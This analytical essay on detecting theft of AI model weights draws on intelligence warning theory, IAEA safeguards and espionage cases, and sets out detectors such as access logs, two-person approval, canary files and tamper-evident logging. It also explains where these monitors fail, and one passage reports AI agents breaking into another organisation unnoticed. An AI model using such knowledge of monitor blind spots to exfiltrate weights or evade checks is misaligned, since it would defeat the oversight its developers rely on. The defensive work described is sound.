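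The analysts used logic and history to work out what any attacker must do, such as supply its troops. They also studied the particular country's military doctrine and what it had done in recent crises. For example, they refined their lists based on the preparations for the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

In Grabo's terms, an indicator is a step on the list, and an indication is information that someone may be taking that step. The distinction stops analysts from confusing what they expect with what they have seen. Ticking off items has never produced a warning by itself. Even before a major war, she cautions, a country may take only a small fraction of the listed steps, and intelligence agencies will observe even fewer.

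She had more faith in a chronology that lists every possible indication by the date it happened rather than the date it was reported. A fragment that made no sense in March may become clear when read with another that arrives in June. The method would also suit a developer, where a colleague's complaint, a change in permissions and an odd copying job may reach three different departments over several months.

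A list of warning signs for model weight transfers could start with what can be deduced, since someone has to read the file and the recipient needs computers that can run the model. Knowledge of how a particular intelligence service recruits people would add more to the list, but past cases would add little for now.

### Noise, deception and silence

Lists don't help much when analysts have too many reports to read. By the CIA inspector general's count, only about 1 in 440 of the agent and refugee reports from Cuba in 1962 was a valid sign of the missiles. Collecting more reports would have helped only if a larger share of the new ones had been valid.

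An opponent can also weaken an indicator deliberately. In 1973, Egypt repeatedly massed troops for exercises near the Suez Canal. Israel called up reservists that spring, at considerable expense, and no attack came. When Egyptian forces gathered again in the autumn, Israeli military intelligence took it for another exercise, and on 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked. Egypt still massed troops before a real attack, but it had also done so for so many harmless exercises that the indicator's likelihood ratio had fallen. Axelsson notes that if software learns what is normal, an intruder can similarly train it to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

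The opposite kind of deception is to suppress a sign, which looks to the analyst as if nothing is happening. The absence of a warning is reassuring only if the detector would probably have picked up a real transfer. In the National Research Council's example, 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy. Among those who pass the stricter test, about 1 in 1,245 still is. The council worried that agencies would take a pass as much stronger reassurance than that and relax their other precautions.

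Grabo observes that there may be fewer signs in the last days before an attack than in the weeks before, because the attacker has finished preparing. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there. Similarly, an insider who has already packed the weights and is waiting for a chance to send them may produce no new log entries, so a security team that looks only at the past week could conclude that the danger has passed.

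### The timeliness condition

A correct warning is still useless if it comes too late. To prevent a transfer, a defender has to satisfy this condition, with the times to detect and complete measured from the same starting point:

time to detect + time to respond < time to complete

Warning time is the time between the alarm and the moment the recipient holds a usable copy. The response has to be completed within that time.

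Suppose sending the weights takes 130 minutes and the alarm goes off after 20, leaving a warning time of 110 minutes. An analyst spends 30 minutes checking the alarm, and a manager takes another 30 to approve cutting the connection. The developer stops the transfer with 50 minutes to spare. If the connection is ten times faster, the transfer takes 13 minutes and ends before the alarm goes off.

The developer can close that gap by slowing the transfer down or by looking for earlier signs. If the insider spent six weeks gaining access and the developer notices in the second week, an hour's response is easily fast enough. The developer can also let software cut the connection without waiting for a person, but this brings back the problem of false alarms. If the company makes 5,000 large transfers a day and the software wrongly stops 1% of them, it will interrupt legitimate work 50 times a day,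 and staff will soon want it turned off.

The response can take much longer when the warning comes from outside the company. An intelligence agency may have to check a report, decide how much of it to reveal and find someone at the developer who is cleared to hear it. Grabo insists that a warning doesn't exist until it reaches the person who can act on it, so these steps count towards the response time.

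### What the nuclear inspectors aim for

The IAEA has turned the same condition into inspection targets for nuclear material. It starts from a "significant quantity", the rough amount needed for a bomb, and estimates the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had everything else ready. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary says that the time to detect a diversion should roughly correspond to the conversion time, and sets timeliness goals for inspectors.

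| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds or mixtures | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

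These goals apply to states where the agency hasn't been able to rule out undeclared nuclear activities. Its 2022 glossary keeps the same quantities and conversion times. The goals are looser than the principle behind them. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have bomb parts within ten days, but the inspectors' goal is to detect the diversion within a month.

For a file, the equivalent of a significant quantity would be the smallest part from which a recipient might get a working model. For the 1 TB example, that is at most 500 GB, the file's size when each weight is stored in half a byte. It may be less if a recipient can restore the missing parts with a little extra training. A developer could test this by deleting parts of its own model and trying to repair it.

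The period over which the developer adds up outgoing data also matters. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in a short time, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. Someone sending 5 GB of weights a day would move the whole 1 TB in 200 days, but a counter that resets every midnight would never show more than 5 GB. Keeping a running total for as long as the model is worth stealing would make more sense.

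Conversion time can be much shorter for model weights than for nuclear material. The IAEA can aim to detect a diversion after it has happened because the state still has work to do before it has a bomb. A recipient with suitable computers ready may need only hours to get the model running, so even a daily check would come too late. The equivalent goal for model weights would be to raise the alarm early enough to stop the transfer before the last necessary piece leaves. An encrypted file sent without its key is a partial exception, somewhat like plutonium that hasn't yet been separated from used fuel, but the key can arrive in a second.

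The IAEA's error rates don't work well for detecting weight transfers either. The IAEA usually designs its accounting tests to have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, and it aims for a 90% chance of detection in some cases and only 20% in others. A 5% false alarm rate is tolerable when inspectors test a limited number of accounts and can measure the material again. Applied to 3,000 employees, it would put about 150 innocent people under suspicion.

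### What it costs to act early

Earlier warnings are usually weaker, so acting on them means disturbing more innocent people. The National Research Council warned that false positives could make organisations lose skilled staff, both people who fall under suspicion and people who leave for fear of it. It recommended that if agencies use the polygraph at all, they treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for punishment.

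How sure a company needs to be depends on what it is about to do. If it can only stop someone or do nothing, stopping them makes sense when

probability of guilt × loss from the transfer > probability of innocence × cost of a wrongful stop

If losing the weights would do 100 times as much harm as a wrongful stop, the threshold for acting is about 1%, and the 3% probability from a single alarm exceeds it. That would justify suspending all 30 or so flagged people, which few companies would want to do. The company can instead check their logs and require a second person to approve any full read of the weights, saving suspensions for stronger evidence.

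Acting on a warning can also expose its source. If only four people knew about a planned sale and the police arrest the buyer the next day, the seller will suspect the other three. During the Second World War, the British often learned from decoded messages where Axis supply ships in the Mediterranean would be. Before attacking a convoy, they sent a reconnaissance plane close enough to be seen, so that the enemy would blame the plane and keep using the code. A developer that gets a tip from an informer could likewise announce a routine audit and have the auditors find the evidence.

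Investigators may prefer to keep watching a suspect because they might learn who else is involved. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a related dilemma with software alarms, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on a waiting time. When model weights are at risk, waiting is safe only while the remaining warning time is longer than the response would take, and investigators may not know how much time remains.

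Confronting a suspect risks making them act faster. In December 2023, Google questioned Linwei Ding, an engineer whom American prosecutors later charged with stealing its AI trade secrets. He promptly resigned and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). The FBI arrested him in California before he could use the ticket, but a suspect who still had a copy to deliver would have had a strong reason to deliver it quickly.

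A developer can make it less risky to keep watching a suspect by quietly removing their access to the real weights. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that OpenAI did something similar in 2026 with an employee accused of hiding a recording device in its offices. It gradually limited his access and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI.

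## Planning: signs of intent and the intelligence that finds them

A developer that detects a transfer during planning may still have months to respond. But there is no suspicious copying to detect at that stage, so the developer has to rely on the planners' behavior, much of which is legal and common.

### What has to happen first

The recipient has to want the weights enough to risk taking them. A company that only needs a good model can download an open one, distill a closed one or wait a few months for something better. Before choosing theft, several people normally discuss it and someone approves the money. Wanting a better model is a weak indicator on its own, because nearly every government and AI company wants one.

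The planners also need a way to get the weights. They might send hackers, use someone who works for the developer or one of its cloud partners, or buy from someone who already has a copy. To choose well, they have to find out who can read the full weights and where those people work. Recruiters and journalists ask many of the same questions for legitimate reasons.

If the plan depends on an insider, the recipient can either recruit an employee or get someone loyal hired. Placing someone is slow, and the person may never get the right access, but nobody at the developer receives a suspicious offer. Recruitment is riskier because people who refuse can report it. Suppose a recruiter approaches five engineers, four refuse, and each of those four has a 30% chance of telling the company. The chance that at least one of them does is

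1 − 0.7^4 = about 76%

Intelligence services lower that risk by getting to know people before asking for anything illegal. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), by a RAND researcher who used to work for the CIA, lists the stages as spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling a source. It gives the classic motives as money, ideology, compromise (such as blackmail) and ego, and adds that many people in AI feel conflicted about their work and that some care more about its dangers than about which country wins. Mulligan is advising American officers on recruiting foreigners, but a foreign service could make the same appeal to a worried engineer in California.

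The insider may also want payment and a way out of the country. In an earlier case, an FBI agent's affidavit (Wu, 2019) accused three men of acting as Saudi agents. Two of them, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, had worked at Twitter. Abouammo received a luxury watch from a Saudi official, and money went into a Lebanese bank account in a relative's name. Alzabarah looked up private data on thousands of users in 2015 and flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him that December. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022.

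Some insiders skip most of these steps. An engineer who offers the weights out of conviction needs no recruiter and perhaps no payment, so there may be nothing to notice until they contact the recipient.

### Human sources

A person who hears the planners talking can report what they intend, which satellite images and access logs don't show. The CIA recruits such sources abroad, and the FBI runs them inside the United States. A developer can't lawfully bribe a foreign official for secrets, but it can encourage its own staff to report unusual approaches from other people.

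When a foreign intelligence officer approaches an employee, the FBI can sometimes use the contact to catch the officer. In 2017, Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk in Nanjing and paid him $3,500. The FBI found out, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. Xu later asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, and the company helped prepare a doctored one. In April 2018, Xu travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer and was arrested by police there. An American court later sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison.

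Human sources are scarce, and a small group of planners may not include one. Mulligan also worries that intelligence officers will hear something important about AI and not recognise it. For example, a source might mention that an institute is expecting a "checkpoint", and the officer might not know that this means a saved copy of a model's weights. He recommends basic AI training for all officers who recruit sources.

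Some sources make things up, often for money. Mulligan warns that language models make this easier by supplying plausible names, documents and technical detail. An agency that hears about a planned sale of weights therefore has to test the source first.

### Intercepted messages and hacked networks

Signals intelligence means collecting communications, and cyber intelligence includes breaking into an opponent's computers and studying the traces hackers leave. Either could turn up a list of target companies, a recruiter's messages to an engineer or a hacking group's research on a developer's staff.

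American agencies may intercept foreigners' communications abroad for intelligence purposes, but they generally need a court order to target someone inside the United States. A developer may monitor its own network within the limits of privacy law, but it would usually be a crime for it to break into a suspected recipient's network, even to look for its own property.

End-to-end encryption hides what people write, but an agency may still see who contacted whom and when. Planners who meet in person may send nothing worth intercepting.

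*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists national intelligence, including human, cyber and signals intelligence, as one of six ways to check that countries are obeying rules on AI. A country can gather intelligence without anyone's permission, and there is plenty of precedent. But other countries have trouble checking the findings, and the paper calls the method's effectiveness unclear. That assessment concerns projects that use thousands of chips for months. A plan to copy model weights can involve far fewer people, so it is probably harder to find.

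### Money and public information

Bank records might show payments to an engineer, or show that a front company bought the engineer's plane tickets. Banks in the United States have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and investigators can obtain account records through legal process. An employer can't get these records, but it can ask staff to declare outside jobs and income.

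The records are less useful when the reward is small or comes later. Xu's $3,500 would hardly stand out in an engineer's account. A recipient can also offer a senior job, shares in a start-up or payment after delivery, which may leave no bank record during planning.

Anyone can search open sources such as company registers, job adverts, social media and conference programmes, subject to privacy law. These searches can reveal an engineer's undeclared second job or show that a recipient is hiring people with unusually specific skills. Baker and colleagues treat open-source information as a supplement to stronger methods. People can keep the incriminating part of a plan off the internet, and most of the foreign ties they publish are innocent.

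### The developer's own counterintelligence

Counterintelligence means finding and stopping other people's spying. A developer can check applicants' histories, ask about outside interests, review building records and search its offices for listening devices. It also sees what staff ask its internal software.

American employers need written permission before getting a background report from an outside firm. Federal law also stops most private employers from using lie-detector tests to screen staff, so AI companies mostly can't use the tests that the National Research Council studied in government. European rules on monitoring employees are often stricter.

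A developer sees little of what happens in employees' homes or on their personal phones, so it depends on employees to report when someone approaches them. They are more likely to do so if they don't expect to become suspects.

### Why the recipient's side may reveal more

During planning, perhaps only one person at the developer knows about the transfer, and that person may not have done anything unusual yet. On the recipient's side, several people may have chosen the target, approved the budget and discussed what to do with the model. Any of them could become a source or write a message that someone intercepts.

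An organisation's discussion of when a rival's secret weights will arrive is also stronger evidence of intent than an engineer's question about where executives meet. Many honest engineers ask that question, but few organisations have an innocent reason for such a discussion.

One good source inside a recipient can expose plans against many companies. In 1981 and 1982, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on the Soviet effort to steal Western technology. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the American response, wrote in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996) that the documents identified more than 200 KGB officers and gave over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. Western governments probably could not have found all these officers and recruits by watching every laboratory and factory that interested the KGB.

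Twitter's warning about Alzabarah also came from outside the company. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had told Twitter that the Saudis were grooming him.

Mulligan gives another reason to start with the recipient. Spies sometimes leave messages in what looks like litter. A security service can't investigate every paper cup dropped in the street, but it can investigate all those dropped by known or suspected intelligence officers. Similarly, the FBI can't look into every coffee an AI engineer has with a stranger, but it can find out whom a known foreign intelligence officer is meeting.

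This approach fails if nobody knows who the recipient is, or if an insider plans to take the weights first and find a buyer later. It also relies on governments to pass on a warning to the developer.

### The OpenAI recording device

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on suspicion of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. The Justice Department charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

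The case still shows in unusual detail what a frontier developer noticed, and when. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Devices of that type sell for $24 on Amazon. The company later determined that the device had been there for about two days, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, says a routine check found it.

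| Alleged sign | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a Saudi royal about joining an AI initiative there | 2025 to October 2026 | After the arrest |
| Questions to an internal tool about meeting rooms and calendars | Days and weeks before installation | After the find |
| Nearly a dozen appearances near the room | September | After the find |
| Chatbot questions about building and hiding a recorder | 24–30 September | After the find |
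| The recorder itself | Installed about 28 September | 30 September |
| A look behind the television, and a second recorder in his bag | 5 October | The same day |
| One-way tickets to Saudi Arabia | For travel on 12 October | By 8 October |

Prosecutors and OpenAI have not said that anyone acted on the earlier signs before the search found the device. Some of those signs were already in OpenAI's records. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Times of Israel, reports that the company had the questions to its internal tool and camera footage of Alfozan near the room. But staff routinely ask about meeting rooms and walk past them. After the find, investigators knew which room and roughly which days mattered, so the same records became much more informative. OpenAI says its own models helped it identify the employee.

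Antena 3 reports that prosecutors accused Alfozan of repeatedly asking Codex, an OpenAI work tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. An alert for staff who look up meetings they aren't involved in might have drawn attention to him sooner, but it would also have flagged people who were merely curious about their employer's dealings with their home country.

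The chatbot questions came from his wife's personal ChatGPT account, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). Most employers would have no access to a spouse's chats. OpenAI does because it runs ChatGPT, but routinely searching customers' conversations for signs of disloyal staff would be a serious intrusion.

The device was found after two days, but prosecutors later described evidence of earlier recording. In a filing on 23 November, they said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. Some appeared to have been uploaded to Dropbox, an online storage service, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If that is right, the recording had gone on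 for weeks before the search, and copies may have left the building before anyone knew there was a problem.

Alfozan's one-way ticket is ambiguous, because people moving home buy one-way tickets whether or not they have stolen anything. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) describes a filing in which prosecutors presented the ticket as a sign that he might flee. His lawyer said the trip was prebooked. According to the Los Angeles Times, Alfozan had said on a podcast that he planned to return to Saudi Arabia eventually.

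Prosecutors also say that the Saudi government paid for his wife's and son's original tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after a cancellation. The defence replied that the serviceman was a relative by marriage and that his wife had left because of her visa, according to *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome that relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

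The 27 October indictment charges him with interception, not economic espionage or trade secret theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). His lawyers deny that he was working for Saudi Arabia and portray him as an overly curious tinkerer. In a November motion, they said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was unfinished.

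On 24 November, a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke his release, and that a hearing was due on 3 December. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January.

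### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding's copying at Google lasted much longer. He began around May 2022, according to the Justice Department, and Google first questioned him in December 2023. He uploaded hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI data centres to a personal account. None of the charges involved model weights.

ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*, an Associated Press story from March 2024, describes what Google missed. Within weeks of the first uploads, a young Chinese technology company offered the engineer, Ding, the post of chief technology officer. He later founded and ran his own company in China. He told Google about neither the offer nor his company. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work.

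Google noticed another upload and questioned him, and he said he wanted a record of his own work. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then checked his past network activity and the security footage, and found the earlier copying and the badge scans.

Ding's public pitch to investors therefore did much to expose a theft that Google's internal monitoring had missed for most of the time it was under way. Google already had Facade, a detector that looks for unusual reading by employees, but such software will struggle to catch someone who steals what they normally work on, and Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres. If anyone had had a reason to look him up, a search of Chinese company records or conference programmes might have revealed his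 outside work earlier.

In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department had cited his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he promised to help China match the international level of computing infrastructure. The application helped show his intent once investigators had the uploads, but by itself it would have been a poor warning sign, since many honest applicants must have made similar promises.

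### Screening staff by nationality or foreign ties

Cases like these add to the pressure on developers to keep some foreigners away from the weights. The senators who wrote to AI companies in April 2026 asked how many Chinese nationals had access.

The security argument is that some governments have more influence over their own citizens than over foreigners. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials can threaten relatives who still live in the country. A shared language and professional network also make an approach easier. Supporters can point to Ding's conviction and to pending cases. In one, described in the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, prosecutors accuse three engineers of moving confidential data to places including Iran.

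Lists of prosecutions don't show how accurate such screening would be, because investigators find more cases in the groups they watch most. Andrew Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018) examined American economic espionage cases from 1997 to 2015. About a fifth of defendants with Chinese names were never proven guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with about a tenth of those with Western names. MIT Technology Review (2021) studied the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, though many cases were still pending.

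Even a large difference in risk would leave nationality a weak indicator. Take the company of 3,000 people with one insider, and suppose that 300 of them come from countries of concern. Nobody has measured how much riskier they are, but assume that each is ten times as likely to be the insider as anyone else. The chance that the insider is one of the 300 is then

(300 × 10) ÷ (300 × 10 + 2,700) = about 53%

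Barring all 300 would remove about half the risk and penalise at least 299 honest people. Each of them has only about a 1 in 570 chance of being the insider. The recipient could then recruit from the other 2,700. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who did enormous damage by spying for Moscow, were both born in the United States.

Screening could also drive away many of developers' best researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, found that people from China made up 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than Americans did. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72% didn't feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer,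 but even if far fewer than 61% left, their departure would help the countries that American developers are competing with.

Fairness is also a problem, since most of the people affected would lose opportunities because of where they were born. Alfozan's first lawyer urged the public not to draw conclusions from his Saudi nationality. Unfair treatment can also harm security. A developer needs to hear from a Chinese engineer whom Chinese intelligence has approached, but that engineer is less likely to come forward if the company already treats them as a suspect.

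American employers aren't free to adopt such a policy anyway. Civil rights law generally forbids larger companies from discriminating by national origin, and immigration law protects many non-citizens from being rejected over their citizenship. There are exceptions for jobs with government security requirements. The deemed-export rules restrict what some foreign staff may see, but they exempt permanent residents such as Alfozan.

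Requiring everyone with access to the weights to disclose outside jobs, foreign funding and contacts with governments is easier to defend. Ding would have broken such a rule by hiding his two companies, whatever his nationality. Alfozan's profile listed him as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh, so disclosure alone might not have raised suspicion. Immigrants tend to have more foreign ties, so a careless reviewer could end up using the answers to screen by nationality. The checks are more manageable when fewer people can read the full weights, because a company can look closely at 20 people of any nationality but not at 3,000.

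## Setup at the source: unusual access, copying and packing

If nobody notices the planning, the next chance to detect a transfer comes when someone uses the developer's systems to prepare it. Security staff can then look at what people did with the weights, which is usually better evidence than whom they met or where they plan to travel.

### What the transfer needs

Someone preparing a covert transfer needs credentials, read access to a complete copy of the weights, space to stage it and a way to move it out. Each of these can leave a record, but legitimate work often leaves the same kind of record.

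| What the transfer needs | Record it can leave | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A login from a new device, or a new permission | A new laptop or a change of team |
| Read access to a complete copy | A storage log entry, or a request for approval | A repair, or a server loading the model |
| Staging space | A large new file, or a packing program running | A backup, or a conversion for new chips |
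| A way out | A new outbound connection, or a drive plugged in | A new supplier |

An outside intruder normally needs all four and may have to search the network for the weights first, which creates more records.

The records only help if someone examines them. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar says that the first break-in by Anthropic's AI agents at another organisation went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Those incidents didn't involve stolen weights, but a log of who read the weights could go unexamined in the same way.

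### RAND's 38 ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal weights, and says attackers have already used the vast majority of them. It rates their feasibility for different attackers, not their visibility, so the signs in this table are inferences from how each category works.

| Category | Attack vectors | Possible sign during setup |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | An unfamiliar program or an unexplained crash |
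| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Failed logins, or a login from an unusual place |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Possibly none, because a forged pass looks valid |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Someone reading a forgotten copy, if anyone logs it |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Faults in the software that runs the model, or odd patterns of questions |
| Unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | Often none in the access logs |
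| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Badge records, camera footage or an unfamiliar device |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | A suspicious software update, or nothing the developer can see |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | Often only normal-looking access by an authorised person |

Intruders who run their own code or steal a password are fairly likely to leave signs, because they have to do things the real user wouldn't, but the signs can be faint. In a breach of the password manager LastPass, attackers exploited outdated media software on an employee's personal computer to record what the employee typed, then used the real password. A system that checks only whether the password is correct wouldn't detect this.

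Attackers who undermine the access control system can be even harder to spot. The hackers behind the SolarWinds breach, for example, forged the tokens that Microsoft's cloud uses to recognise authorised users. Someone who picks up signals leaking from the hardware may never open the weights file, so the storage log would not record the theft.

Looking for unusual file access won't reveal distillation or model extraction, which RAND includes among the attacks specific to AI.

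According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and often state-backed groups that maintain access to a network, go undiscovered for years, so a month without signs of intrusion is weak evidence that no intruder is present.

### Comparing access with normal work

A useful access log records which account read which part of the model, when, from which machine and how much it read. Most reads of the full model come from software. If a developer has 500 inference servers and each loads the full model when it restarts once a week, the log will show 500 innocent full reads a week. Raising an alarm for every full read would be useless, but full reads by anything other than the serving software might be rare enough to investigate.

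An intruder could take over the serving software's account, so the log should also record where each request came from. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it rejects operations on sensitive resources that come from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. A request rejected this way is also a strong indicator, since someone may have stolen the credential.

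A researcher who copies checkpoints every day is a harder case. Suppose they make five copies on an average day and the number varies at random, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. An alarm set to go off at six copies would go off on about 38% of honest days. If the researcher makes one extra copy for a foreign buyer, the chance of an alarm that day rises only to about 56%:

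likelihood ratio = 0.56 ÷ 0.38 = about 1.5

That is almost worthless as evidence.

Checking what happens to each copy would help more. A researcher who copies a checkpoint to test it will normally start a job that loads it. A copy that no job has loaded by the next day may be worth asking about, although researchers sometimes abandon experiments. An interface that let researchers run tests without getting the file would remove the routine reason for copying it.

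### Requiring a second person

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule, under which nobody can get access to the weights alone. An employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period.

An insider therefore has to deceive or recruit a colleague, who might report the request. The rule also gives security staff the list of approvals they need to check the read records.

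The second person may not look very closely. The February 2026 Risk Report describes a similar problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which often asks its user to approve a command before running it. Anthropic found that these reviews appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thinks this is probably because reviewers almost never see anything malicious and become less careful. An engineer who approves several requests for weights every day could become careless in the same way. The developer can measure this by occasionally sending reviewers a fake request they should refuse.

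Approval for access doesn't cover everything a person does with it. An engineer with permission to repair a server could make a private copy of the weights during the same session. Reviewers would have to compare the stated reason for access with what the engineer did, and look for mismatches such as a repair that leaves a new 1 TB file in an unrelated folder.

Most companies also let some people get around the usual rules in an emergency. Experts told RAND that a few people, for example in the legal department or the team that keeps the systems running, may have "break glass" access to every encryption key. They may not be security specialists, and their access can bypass several layers of defence at once. If staff don't start using emergency access as a shortcut, it should be rare enough for someone to review every use.

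### Finding every copy

An inventory lists each authorised copy of the weights, where it is and who is responsible for it. RAND expects developers to monitor copies from SL2 upwards and considers it critical to keep them on a limited number of monitored systems.

Stray copies appear without bad intent. Training can leave old checkpoints behind, and a researcher may forget to delete a temporary copy. Backups can also have weaker protection than the main file. For example, attackers got into user data that Uber had backed up outside its main systems. Thiergart (2025) said in her May talk, *Security*, that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. She co-leads a task force that is trying to make SL5 achievable for American developers.

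Software can look for unlisted copies of the weights by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of files' contents. Identical files have the same hash, but compressing, encrypting or converting a file changes its hash, so the search also has to flag any very large unregistered file. Many of these will be training data or ordinary backups.

The timing of the search matters as well. Suppose an insider keeps a staged copy on a server for 6 hours and the software checks that server once a day, at a random time. The chance of finding the copy is

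6 ÷ 24 = 25%

With a weekly check, it falls to about 4%. The developer can avoid this problem by recording each large file when it appears, as long as the machine is set up to report it.

### Alarms for packing

Compressing, splitting or converting the weights can use a lot of processing power and disk space. A program that compresses 500 MB a second takes about 33 minutes to compress the 1 TB file. An alarm triggered when packing starts, rather than when the finished file appears, gives an analyst time to investigate before the packing is finished.

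Honest engineers do the same kind of work, for example when they convert a model to fewer bytes per weight to make it cheaper to run. A conversion alone is therefore a weak indicator. A better alarm would check whether the converted file went where the serving software normally loads models, and whether the person who converted it works on that software.

Developers usually store large models in many parts. An alarm that checks each part separately could miss someone who gradually collects the whole set, so the software needs to keep a running total of what each account has collected.

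Two measures in Anthropic's February report could interfere with packing. Only approved programs can run on employees' devices, and technical controls stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. An attempt blocked by either restriction can serve as a warning. But approved programs include ordinary tools that can copy and compress files, so the measures won't stop everyone.

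### Canary files

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to turn a model file into a tripwire. Some models use Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when someone loads the file. This is normally a security risk, because an attacker could hide malicious code in a model. NVIDIA uses the same feature for defence:

1. A security engineer gets a unique internet address from Thinkst, a company that runs a canary service.
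2. The engineer adds a little code to a model file that makes any computer loading it look up that address. The model otherwise works normally.
3. The engineer leaves the file in a private repository where authorised staff are unlikely to use it.
4. If someone loads the file, their computer looks up the address, and Thinkst alerts the developer.

NVIDIA says well-placed canaries cause few false alarms, since no honest user should want the file. It doesn't give a detection rate.

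The main drawback for detecting a transfer is that this alarm goes off when someone loads the file, which may be after it has reached the recipient. It won't work if the recipient's computer has no internet connection. The method also depends on Pickle, but NVIDIA itself recommends safer formats such as safetensors, which stores a model's numbers without code that runs on loading.

A developer can get an earlier warning by leaving a decoy file in storage and setting an alarm for any attempt to read it. The alarm works with every file format and can go off before the file leaves the building. But backup programs and virus scanners also read files, so the developer would have to exempt them, and an intruder who controlled one could read the decoy unnoticed.

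Canaries work best against someone exploring an unfamiliar network. An insider who already knows where the real weights are has no reason to open a decoy, and the administrator who put it there knows to avoid it.

### If an administrator controls the logs

All these detectors depend on records that an administrator may be able to delete or change. The usual defence is to send each record immediately to a separate system run by different people. The administrator can then stop new records from arriving but can't remove those already sent.

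Hashes can also reveal tampering with the logs. Each log entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An administrator with full control could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, unless the developer regularly saves the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't reach. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware that protects the logs.

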